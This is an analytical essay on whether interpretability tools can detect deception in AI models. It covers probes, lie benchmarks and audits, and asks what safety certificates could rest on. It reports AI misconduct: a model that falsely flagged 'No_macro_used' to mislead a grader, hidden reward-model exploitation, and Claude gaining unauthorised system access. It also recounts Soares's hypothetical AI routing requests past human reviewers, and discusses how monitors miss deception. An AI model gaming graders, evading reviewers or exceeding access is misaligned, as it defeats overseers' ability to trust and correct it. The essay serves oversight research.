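A plover may drag one wing along the ground as though injured when a fox approaches its nest. The fox follows what looks like easy prey, and the plover flies away once the fox is far enough from the nest. The plover deceives the fox on a functional definition of deception, but on the traditional definition it does so only if it intends the fox to believe something false.

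It is hard to find out whether an animal intends to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish passive, conditioned and tactical deception, following research on animals. Camouflage is passive. Deception is conditioned if the animal has learned that a misleading act brings a reward, and tactical if the animal adapts the act to whoever it is misleading. Suppose a dog once got extra attention for a sore paw and still limps long after the paw has healed. It may want its owner to believe it is hurt, or it may only have learned that limping brings attention. Smith and colleagues question whether dogs have a *theory of mind*, the ability to represent what others think.

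An experiment could separate these explanations by changing what the owner knows. A dog that wants its owner to think it is injured has less reason to limp if it has just noticed the owner watching it run, while a dog that limps only out of habit should limp as usual. The owner must behave the same way in both conditions, or the dog could be responding to the difference in behaviour.

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* applies a similar standard to language models. By its definition, *strategic* deception depends on what the model believes others think and how it expects them to respond. A model trained to always say that the sky is green isn't strategically deceptive, because it would say so whatever anyone believed. Neither is a purely sycophantic model, which lacks the flexibility to behave differently when circumstances change.

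### What a "deception" feature might mark

The "sycophancy" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet may mark Claude's flattery without being a concept of flattery, just as a plover may mislead foxes without having the concept of deception. Chalmers allows that Claude might have the explicit goal of being sycophantic, in which case it would be using the concept, but the results don't show whether it does.

A feature that researchers have labelled "deception" could likewise mark the concept or the conduct. The difference would show up in two of the following four situations:

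| What the model is doing | A feature for the concept | A feature for the conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly misleading a user | Active | Active |
| Writing an honest story about a swindler | Active | Inactive |
| Misleading a user without representing this as deception | Inactive | Active |
| Adding two numbers | Inactive | Inactive |

Comparing only deliberate lies with ordinary arithmetic would not distinguish a feature for the concept of deception from a feature for deceptive behavior. A monitor based on the concept feature would raise false alarms about novelists and miss any system that, like the plover, misleads others without having the concept. A feature could also have more specific content, such as that the *user* is lying, and a monitor based on it would then mistake the user's lies for the system's.

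### Deception without deceptive steps

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that a system could mislead its operators even if it had a mechanism for suppressing deceptive thoughts. He imagines an AI that sends experiments to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it against deception so thoroughly that it shuts down any thought it recognises as leading towards deception.

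The AI notices that unusually long instructions lead to long delays. From this pattern it estimates a chance of more than 1% that the laboratory will stop working for 200 years, so it treats the problem as serious. The delays occur because people are reviewing the instructions, but the AI's reasoning stalls whenever it gets close to this explanation, since thinking about how to avoid review is a step towards deception.

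Another part of the AI detects the stalling and tries a method that has often worked before, translating a difficult problem into an abstract one. It draws a network in which some points happen to represent the operators and some numbers represent how carefully they check. A search then finds a solution, which is to wait for a certain weekday and send a dozen small requests before the long one. The plan gets the instructions past the reviewers, and the mechanism that blocks deceptive thoughts doesn't stop it because that mechanism has never had to work on abstract networks. Extending it to them might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route data.

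Each step is ordinary, useful reasoning. Soares argues that the usefulness of deception is a fact about the AI's situation, and that a good general problem-solver will tend to find and exploit such facts. Developers can train an AI to avoid openly deceptive thoughts without making it much less capable, but stopping it from combining useful methods in new ways would cripple it.

Soares calls his story fanciful, but a simpler case has occurred. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria, studying simulated organisms in 2000, tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that stopped replicating during the test and started again afterwards. These organisms presumably had no concepts. Ofria eventually succeeded by watching for the outcome he didn't want and stopping it when it began, a method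 that didn't depend on how the organisms produced that outcome.

Soares's AI is a less clear case of lacking the concept, since it can recognise many deceptive thoughts. It has part of the concept but fails to apply it to a plan in an unfamiliar form. It therefore belongs somewhere between the swindler and the plover in the table.

The best reply to Soares is that his AI avoids deception only by reflex. An AI that *wanted* to be honest would also use its full intelligence to be honest. It would translate the abstract plan back into ordinary terms, notice that the plan worked by getting past the reviewers, and reject it. The AI in his story does translate the plan back, but it treats the block on its own thinking as a fault to repair.

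This reply shows that the outcome depends on what the AI wants, but not that developers can make an AI want to be honest. Punishing deceptive thoughts might produce only the reflex. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center suggested that developers would be more likely to train an AI to report its own thinking faithfully. Soares answered that the difficulty would remain, because an AI that understood its own thinking might still not care about reporting it. The original reply also requires the AI to have a good concept of deception. Without one, the AI can't check its plans for deception, so removing the concept would remove this safeguard.

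### Which cell a safety claim is about

A developer who claims that a system doesn't deceive people is placing it in the right-hand column of the table, with the novelist and the calculator. Claiming that it has no concept of deception places it in the bottom row, with the plover and the calculator. On a functional definition of deception, proving that a system lacks the concept wouldn't prove that it doesn't deceive people. On the traditional definition it might come close, but the system could still mislead people in ways that harmed them, even if this didn't count as deception.

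Language models trained on human text almost certainly have a concept of deception. That text is full of swindles, false alibis and surprise parties, and a model that couldn't represent deception would be bad at predicting how a detective story continues. The safety question is whether such a model deceives people or only describes deception, as a novelist does, and finding the concept inside the model doesn't help to answer that.

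A useful assistant could still form the concept of deception if a developer removed every mention of it from the training text. The assistant would have to represent what people want and what they wrongly believe, as a tutor does when correcting a pupil's mistake. A model that can think about goals, causes and false beliefs already has what it needs to think of causing a false belief on purpose.

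Systems that learn from something other than human writing are more likely to lack a concept of deception. A program that learns to trade or play poker by trial and error, for example, may well have no such concept. But this offers little protection against deceptive behavior, because training reinforces a bluff that wins money whether or not the program represents what the other players believe.

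## What does a failed search for deception show?

Suppose an auditor searches a poker program for a concept of deception and finds nothing. The auditor tried certain kinds of decoder on certain layers and inputs, and none detected the concept. To conclude that the program lacks the concept, the auditor needs the further premise that the search would have found it if it were there.

A failed search for deception is strong evidence of its absence only if the search would probably have found deception had it been there. A search can miss a concept because the decoder is too simple or reads the wrong layer, or because none of the inputs led the model to use the concept. Someone may also mislabel a state that the decoder correctly detects.

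### A guarantee about linear readers

For one family of decoders, there is an exact account of when a search must fail. *LEACE* (2023) presents a method for erasing a concept from a network's activations while changing them as little as possible. Let $X$ be an activation and $Z$ its label, such as "lying" or "honest". No linear reader, such as a linear probe, can predict the label better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every label:

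$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = i] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{for every label } i$$

"Better" here means a lower average loss, for any convex (bowl-shaped) loss function, including the usual losses for training probes. Half of the proof is short. Because the loss is convex, a linear probe's average loss on a group of activations is never lower than its loss on the group's average activation. If the lying and honest groups have the same average activation, the probe can do no better than if it received that activation every time, in which case it could only guess.

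To make the averages equal, LEACE rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the part that correlates with the label, and reverses the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, this removes at most one direction. A great deal can remain, as in these four activations:

| Activation | Label |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Honest |
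| (−1, −1) | Honest |
| (1, −1) | Lying |
| (−1, 1) | Lying |

Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing and a linear probe could only guess. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for each honest case and −1 for each lie. The colours of the discs in the Othello network were hidden from linear probes in the same way. The later layers of a network aren't linear, so the model might use a concept that no linear probe can find. *LEACE* cites evidence that networks encode features linearly, which would make such cases uncommon, but this is an empirical claim, not part of the theorem.

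A linear score can still reveal lies, because the theorem covers only certain ways of grading the reader's answers. Suppose honest responses always score 0, while a third of lies score 2 and the rest score −1. Both groups average 0, yet any nonzero score must come from a lie. To rule out every possible reader, an auditor would have to show that the activations are statistically independent of the label, which is much harder to do from a sample.

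### Probes for lies

Most methods of searching for deception are supported by test results rather than a proof that they work. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on a model that had been told to be either honest or deceptive, then tested them in scenarios where the model deceived without being told to, such as concealing insider trading. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found that the released code set the alarm threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the detector scores a whole response by its average. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a role-playing test.

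A larger benchmark from the same year, Liars' Bench, contains 72,863 lies and honest responses generated by four open models. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it is not under pressure to lie. Probes trained on instructed lies did little better than chance on most of the benchmark's seven datasets. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) observes that the benchmark's detectors perform especially poorly when nothing in the transcript reveals the lie.

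In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has been shown to know it. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's probe at layer 20 had only a 12% chance of scoring a random lie above a random honest answer, when guessing would give 50%. A probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranked the lies well, but it still flagged none of them at the benchmark's threshold. An auditor who had tried only layer 20, or looked only at which answers were flagged, would have reported that the probe found nothing.

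The good ranking is also less impressive than it looks, because 125 of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge ranks lies above honest answers about 92% of the time, without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore picked out the 190 replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. At the middle layer, directions made by having the model play deceptive and honest characters did no better on these replies than random directions could.

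Another direction did better, separating lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. The researchers found it by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. It seems to detect whether the model can answer the question, which helps catch this kind of lie but is not a concept of deception. When the researchers allowed a 1% false alarm rate on each dataset's own honest answers, none of the six detectors they tried caught half of the lies on any model.

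Some results are more encouraging. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on Qwen models that also detects deception in two other families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and still works when the prompt format or language changes. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 open models and found that all four worked better on more capable models. But both studies used prompts to make the models lie, and a model that has learned to conceal something may lie differently.

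To find out, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models with secrets. One assumes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine endings when it translates the user's diary into French, but when asked, it replies that it has no information about the user's gender. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest responses it clears, so guessing scores 0.5:

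| What the detector uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Activations during the response (the Goldowsky-Dill method) | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Activations when the model answers "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| The model's yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| The model's written reasoning and reply, read by another model | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |

An auditor would learn almost nothing about a model like these from a clear result on the first or third detector. Recalibrating for each setting might recover some of the loss, since the first detector still ranked lies above honest responses about 75% of the time, but the auditor would need labelled lies from each setting. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors used on data unlike their training data could also fail in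 the opposite way, by raising false alarms at impractical rates.

### Finding lies to test on

An estimate of how many lies a detector catches is only as reliable as the labels marking which statements are lies. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need of models clearly trying to make someone believe something false.

Some apparent deception may be habit. One example is a model that summarised loan applications and was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. The monitor did not detect this, but the model may have been hiding its bias or may only have picked up a way of writing about certain people.

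Other cases look like fiction. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret agent who has to assure the President that classified documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered by describing its own ramrod posture and unwavering gaze, as a novelist might. A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, then found it so hard to convince it otherwise that "I am Qwen" may have been an honest mistake.

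Even simple labels can be wrong. One Liars' Bench dataset counts a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question as a lie if the model answers the question correctly in harmless settings. But if the official answer is wrong, a response labelled as a lie may be true. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check Llama's responses, and it disputed the official answer for 34% of the responses labelled as lies, compared with 13% of those labelled honest.

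One remedy is to read the model's written reasoning, and Cooney and colleagues kept only responses in which the model reasoned openly about the secret before denying it. They acknowledge that this is circular. To show that a response is a lie, researchers must show that the model believes otherwise, which already requires a way of detecting the lie. The detector that reads the reasoning therefore scored 0.82 partly because of how they chose the examples. Their selection would also exclude a model that kept its secret without writing about it, which would be the most worrying kind of liar.

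### A planted aim that one tool missed

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by studying a model that has been deliberately trained to behave in the way they are looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to exploit errors in *reward models*, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It had learned about 52 quirks of reward models, such as a fondness for recipes containing chocolate, from invented documents about an Oxford study that listed them. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these quirks and conceal that it was doing so.

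An AI agent then had to discover the hidden aim using a sparse autoencoder and an NLA, which describes activations in words. Both had been trained on general text that contained none of the invented documents, and both read the same layer, just before the model's midpoint. The sparse autoencoder had features for particular quirks, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA's descriptions often named that idea, and a few mentioned the Oxford study.

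An auditor with only the sparse autoencoder could have truthfully reported finding no sign that the model represented errors in reward models. The failure came from the tool, since agents in an earlier study had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the documents. An audit at the researchers' usual layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, would also have missed this central concept, because the NLAs' outputs there mentioned particular quirks but never reward models.

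The NLA may have had an unfair advantage. Its verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so it had also learned about the Oxford study. It might have detected chocolate in the activation and filled in the rest from what it had learned. The failure at the later layer is some evidence against this, because the NLA there was built from the same model and would have had the same knowledge. Still, a sparse autoencoder starts without that knowledge, so the comparison isn't purely between two ways of reading an activation.

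Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that NLAs may also miss information that other tools could detect, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, because a model might be unable to put it into words. Feature labels can also be unreliable. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), sparse autoencoder features labelled as deception failed to detect clear cases of strategic lying. Automatic labelling may have missed the relevant features, or the lying may have arisen from computations spread too widely for any one feature to capture. In the same study's insider-trading scenarios, patterns across features distinguished some kinds of response from others, so the features may hold more information than their labels suggest.

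### A rigged calculator and an untrue flag

A search can also find something whose meaning is unclear. In one case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Claude had been told that users couldn't see the tool's output, but also that it should report results accurately.

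The NLA's descriptions referred to deception and something being incorrect, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. They also traced which features led to the answer and found that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool and relied on that number more than on the tool's result.

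The conclusion about planning rests on a failed search for references to deception at earlier tokens. The NLA had missed Claude's suspicion in the blackmail test, so its failure to find any here is weak evidence. Tracing the features is better evidence, but it only explains where 491 came from, not why Claude didn't mention 492. Claude may have ignored a result it thought was wrong, or it may have wanted the user to believe the tool had returned 491.

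The second case comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true at the top of its script. According to the NLA, it was thinking about how its work would be graded and meant the flag to mislead the grader. Nothing in its written output mentioned this.

Here the NLA's text and the behaviour point the same way, so deception is a more natural reading than in the calculator case. But the model might have written the flag as a note of the requirement and then failed to meet it. Or training might have rewarded scripts that declare their own compliance, leaving the model with a habit of writing such flags. We could separate these readings by changing what the model has to gain from misleading someone:

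| Change to the situation | If the model means to mislead | If it is careless or acting from habit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude learns that the user can see the tool's output | It mentions 492 | It still reports 491 without comment |
| Mythos Preview learns that nobody will check for macros | It leaves out the flag | It still writes the flag |

These tests have a weakness, because telling a model who is watching may also remind it to be careful. Researchers could try to avoid this by changing the model's internal state instead of the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar with Claude Opus 4.6. They asked it for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered Claude with the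 difference, as they had done with the rabbit and the mouse. Claude gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. The behaviour was fragile and didn't reproduce on the public version of the model. Still, researchers could use the same method in the macro case, replacing "the grader will check this" with "nobody will check this" to see whether the flag disappears.

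The two cases are underdetermined at present, but the rival readings predict different behaviour, so further tests could settle them. Some finer questions may have no answer. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who has left a keycard at home. They suspect there is, in Quine's phrase, "no fact of the matter" about whether this person believes it is on the bed, in the bedroom, or on a flat surface somewhere. The same may be true of whether Mythos Preview meant to fool "the grader" or "whatever reads the script", but an auditor doesn't need that answer.

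### How far a miss should change our minds

We can calculate what a failed search is worth. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the concept is present. Let $s$ be the search's sensitivity, the share of such concepts that it finds, and let $f$ be its false-alarm rate. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the concept is present becomes

$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{miss}) = \frac{(1-s)\,p}{(1-s)\,p + (1-f)(1-p)}$$

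Take 200 programs, half of which have a concept of deception, and a search that finds 80% of such concepts and gives false alarms 5% of the time. It misses the concept in 20 of the 100 programs that have it, and correctly finds nothing in 95 of the 100 that don't. So it comes back empty 115 times, and in 20 of those cases, or 17%, the concept is there. Other starting points give very different results:

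| Probability before the search | Share of such concepts the search finds | Probability after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 30% | 42% |
| 99% | 80% | 95% |

The first two rows might describe a poker program that learned by trial and error. The last might describe a language model trained on human writing, and such a model almost certainly has a concept of deception. If a good search finds no such concept in the language model, it has probably missed one that is there. The same result from the same tool would be considerably more reassuring about the poker program.

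The formula also applies to lies and hidden goals. Cooney and colleagues judge that researchers are far from being able to say with at least 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a particular goal. If the model were equally likely to have or lack that belief before the search, and the search had a 5% false alarm rate, finding nothing would justify that confidence only if the search detected at least 95% of such beliefs.

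A second failed search with a different tool adds evidence only if that tool can find concepts the first one misses. If two tools each found 80% of concepts and their misses were unrelated, two failed searches would reduce a 50% probability to about 4%. If the second tool missed exactly the same concepts as the first, the probability would stay near 17%, where the first search left it. Tools that were trained on the same examples or that read the same layer are likely to share many of their misses.

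### Concepts outside the test

The calculation requires the search's sensitivity, which researchers estimate by running the search on cases where they already know the answer. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested an audit by a person and an AI agent on three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. The audit caught all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models. But an audit that caught only 37% of saboteurs would still have a 5% chance of catching all three. The saboteurs had also not been trained to conceal their sabotage, and the researchers limit their conclusion to overt sabotage.

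*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test, with 56 models that have planted behaviours, such as secret loyalties, that the models don't admit to when asked. Testing more models makes the estimate more precise, but only for behaviours like those someone thought to plant.

Suppose a search finds 80% of familiar concepts, and half of the concepts that worry us are unfamiliar. Its overall sensitivity is 40% if it finds none of the unfamiliar ones and 90% if it finds all of them. Starting from even odds that a concept is present, a search that finds nothing would leave a probability between 10% and 39% that it is there. Testing the search on more familiar concepts wouldn't narrow this range, because the range comes entirely from not knowing how many unfamiliar concepts the search finds.

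Researchers can partly imitate unfamiliarity. One team can plant a behaviour without telling the team that searches for it, or researchers can exclude every mention of a concept from a tool's training data, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with their sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's failure suggests that sensitivity can fall sharply when a concept is new to the tool. But in both cases somebody knew the behaviour or concept well enough to plant it.

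The chess concepts that researchers found in AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters come closer, because people apparently didn't know them before the search. But to work out the search's sensitivity, the researchers would also have to count the concepts it missed, and nobody has a list of those.

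## What could a certificate rest on?

An auditor who finds nothing can report that, along with what the search might have missed. But people who rely on a certificate usually can't repeat the search. They need some assurance that a second competent auditor, with the same model and tools, would have reached a conclusion that doesn't contradict the first auditor's, even if the two reports emphasised different things.

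The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file documentation of "the general logic of the AI system". A provider could try to meet this requirement by describing the circuit behind a decision.

### Would a second auditor agree?

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how often two such descriptions would differ. GPT-2 Small had to supply the right name in sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. Finding the circuit for this task involves seven choices, including how to score the connections, how to disable the rest of the network, and how to measure whether the circuit still works. Mahale took every option from published software and registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of whether it lay mostly in early, middle or late layers, and whether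 it was sparse, moderate or distributed.

One scoring method crashed on the software's own standard task, which left 15,840 combinations of choices. No circuit met the required standard in 8,279 of these, so 7,561 produced a statement. If $n_c$ of $N$ analyses produce statement $c$, the chance that two different analyses disagree is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

For example, if ten auditors split four, three and three among three statements, 66 of the 90 ordered pairs disagree, so $F$ is about 73%. Mahale's result was almost the same, 73.2%. The most common statement, with 41.1% of the analyses, placed the behaviour mainly in early layers. The next most common, with 28.5%, placed it mainly in late layers.

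Mahale proposes that a provider should file a statement only if a large enough share of defensible analyses support it. Even a lenient standard of 80% would exclude every statement in the study. Requiring the same measure of whether a circuit works reduced the disagreement to 59.4%, while standardising any other single choice left it above 70%. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, but when Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about which layers mattered most.

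Among circuits of equal size, pairs of discovered circuits disagreed 27.5% of the time and pairs of random ones 42.3%. The search methods therefore pick up something about the network, but too little for two auditors to rely on getting the same answer. Without matching for size, random circuits disagreed less often than discovered ones, in 67.7% of pairs, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component of this small model and so always produces the same statement.

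Bayat Makou and colleagues' finding that different circuits can share one mechanism doesn't explain this disagreement, because Mahale's circuits got different sentences right. Their results on individual sentences matched hardly more often than their accuracy alone would predict. The 73.2% may, however, exaggerate how much real auditors would disagree, because a third of the statements came from circuits with only ten connections. Circuits that small got only about half the sentences right, so a competent auditor would probably not submit one. Still, circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 connections produced different statements more than half the time.

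The study covers one small model and one task, so nobody knows whether the figures would be similar for a large model. Mahale registered a plan to repeat it on a small Pythia model but hadn't yet run that experiment.

Auditors could agree more often if they reported only the parts of a circuit that stay the same when the analysis changes. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) guarantees this for changes to the set of examples. The procedure deletes examples at random, searches for the circuit using the rest, and repeats this many times. It includes a component only if nearly every run does, and makes no claim about components on which the runs disagree.

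Suppose each run deletes each example with probability 0.9, and a component appears in more than 95% of runs. If someone replaces five examples, all five will be missing from $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the runs, so the replacement can't affect those runs. Even if it removed the component from all the other 41%, the component would still appear in over 54% of runs, which is a majority.

For pictures of African crocodiles, this procedure kept neurons that respond to teeth and left out some that respond to birds. But if every picture also showed muddy water, neurons that respond to muddy water could be just as stable. The guarantee also doesn't cover switching to a different measure of whether the circuit works, and the measure was the most influential choice in Mahale's study.

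Both studies concern which components matter, so even perfect agreement on that would not settle what they mean, as with the gate that can be read as AND or OR.

### Four possible bases

How much auditors need to settle about meaning depends on what the certificate says:

| Basis | What a certificate might say | What it assumes about meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of a representation | The program has no concept of deception | Which internal states would count as that concept |
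| Agreement among readings | This state doesn't affect what the model tells customers | Which readings are admissible |
| Tested behaviour or inability | The model couldn't get past these monitors | Almost nothing about internal states |
| Unusual activity | The model's activity stayed within its normal range | Nothing about what the activity represents |

A certificate of absence needs a theory of content and a search sensitive enough to find the concept if it is present. The certificate is false if the search misses the concept, and even a true certificate doesn't rule out deception like the plover's. It would suit the poker program better than a language model trained on human writing, if the auditor also reports how often the search finds concepts known to be present.

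### What every reading agrees on

An auditor who can't choose between readings may still be able to certify what they have in common. Suppose a shop uses a model to answer questions about parcels. One internal state represents whether the parcel has arrived, and auditors disagree about another, $q$. One auditor reads $q = 1$ as "the customer believes something false" and another as "the customer is asking for someone else". Researchers set both states to each value and record what happens:

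| Parcel state | $q$ | What the model tells the customer | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived | 0 | It has arrived | The conversation ends |
| Arrived | 1 | It has arrived | A member of staff joins |
| Not arrived | 0 | It hasn't arrived | The conversation ends |
| Not arrived | 1 | It hasn't arrived | A member of staff joins |

The auditors disagree about why the model calls a member of staff. The first thinks it is getting help for a confused customer, and the second thinks it is having someone check who the customer is. On both readings, $q$ makes no difference to what the model tells customers about their parcels, so both auditors could certify that. Only the first could certify that the model keeps track of customers' mistakes.

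A claim passes this test if it is true on every admissible reading. Some philosophers treat vague words similarly, counting "He is bald" as true if it is true wherever we might reasonably draw the line. A certificate could rest on this test even if Quine were right that no fact favours one reading over another, because it doesn't require choosing between them. Mahale's rule for filing statements is similar but looser. It applies to analyses rather than readings, and it allows some disagreement instead of requiring every defensible analysis to support the statement.

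The main difficulty is deciding which readings to allow. If auditors exclude too many, the certificate may depend on an assumption that all the remaining readings share. If they allow any reading that fits, including ones as contrived as Sutter and colleagues' most complicated alignment maps, the readings may have very little in common. Auditors would have to justify where they set the limit, and would probably appeal to charity or simplicity again to do so.

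The experiment might also miss an effect that $q$ has on the message only when a third state is active, such as one for expensive orders. Researchers could check every combination of states in a tiny model, but not in a language model. And the certificate covers only $q$, so the shop's model could still mislead customers in ways that don't involve $q$.

This basis also can't support some of the claims people most want. If a state can be read as either "deceiving the user" or "playing a role", the claim that the model didn't deceive the user may be true under only one of those readings.

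### Behaviour across settings

Friedman and Duede would put less weight on internal states and more on what a model does in many different settings. They propose varying the model's training and standing instructions, its prompts, the tools it can use, and how much earlier conversation it can see. They want the tests to be *severe*, meaning that a model would almost certainly fail them if the claim about it were false.

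Their case for starting with behaviour draws on research on electric fish. Scientists studied how these fish process electrical signals by applying signals across the whole body. Watching the fish hunt showed that whole-body signals were mainly for communication and that prey produced much more local ones. When the scientists applied local signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, researchers who don't know what a model does in different settings may not know which internal mechanisms to look for.

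Friedman and Duede also describe an experiment by Geng and colleagues on whether a model's opinions change over a long interaction. In one case, the researchers asked models whether to ban single-use plastics and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about such questions, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. An auditor can use this result without deciding whether models have beliefs. It suggests that a certificate based on short conversations shouldn't be taken to cover long ones.

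Google DeepMind based a safety case on tests of this general kind in 2025. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. To do so, the model would need both awareness of its situation and the stealth of a top human expert, and tests indicated it didn't have both.

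The argument doesn't label any internal state, but outside reviewers still questioned its definitions and assumptions, so they could accept every test result and reject the conclusion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the argument for three months. They found no definition of "severe harm" and couldn't tell whether "the model" included its tools and long-term memory. They also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million without any concealment.

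A more general objection is that behaviour in tests may not represent behaviour in use. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, it will pass every test it recognises, so those tests aren't severe tests of its behaviour in use. This is a practical concern because the NLA readings suggest that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes suspects a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

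A model can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A certificate limited to what Claude does when it knows its actions are real wouldn't have covered these cases.

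Auditors can make tests more realistic and examine records of actual use. They can also look inside the model for signs that it represents its situation as a test, but that requires labelling an internal state, which behavioural testing was meant to avoid. Friedman and Duede accept that good behaviour in one setting doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another, and think it responsible to claim only what the evidence supports. On their approach, a certificate should state which settings the auditors tested.

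### Alarms without labels

A monitor can also flag unusual internal activity without identifying what it represents, as Cao and colleagues' detector did for illegal moves in Othello. Auditors must still decide what counts as normal and how to measure distance from it. They must also assume that harmful behaviour involves unusual activity. If a model often flattered its users while the auditors were recording its normal range, flattery would look normal.

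Harmless but unfamiliar inputs can also cause false alarms. Suppose a model gives a million responses, of which 100 are harmful, and the detector flags half of the harmful responses and 1% of the others. It will flag 50 harmful responses and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 200 is real. Someone then has to investigate each alarm, and may need to interpret the activity after all. This basis is therefore better suited to deciding when to investigate than to certifying that a model is safe.

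### How developers use interpretability now

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests that interpretability might help build safety cases by identifying representations of harmful concepts such as deception or malice. Developers currently give it a smaller role. Lindsey writes that tools for translating internal activity into text now inform monitors at Anthropic but aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

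Lindsey also says the company wants them to improve because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who monitor only what it writes may therefore miss more. The UK AI Security Institute also warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers have a poor understanding of how well they work.

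OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. If a probe is used only to choose which conversations to review further, its label can be somewhat wrong without doing much damage, as long as it selects the right conversations. But if the later reviewers see only what the probes select, they won't catch the conversations that the probes miss.

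How accurate a label must be depends on the decision it supports. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of a *felicitous falsehood*, a simplification that is true enough for its purpose. It recommends that a safety case identify its simplifications and argue that each is true enough for the decision. The label "deception" may be true enough for sending a conversation to a reviewer, since a mistake wastes only the reviewer's time, but it may not be true enough for telling a regulator that a model lied.

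Anthropic's Risk Report shows how interpretability can contribute to a safety case that doesn't depend on it alone. The company argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, based on its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, the way it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in an assessment of this kind for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also argues that its safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if such misalignment exists, so a mistaken label wouldn't by itself defeat the case.

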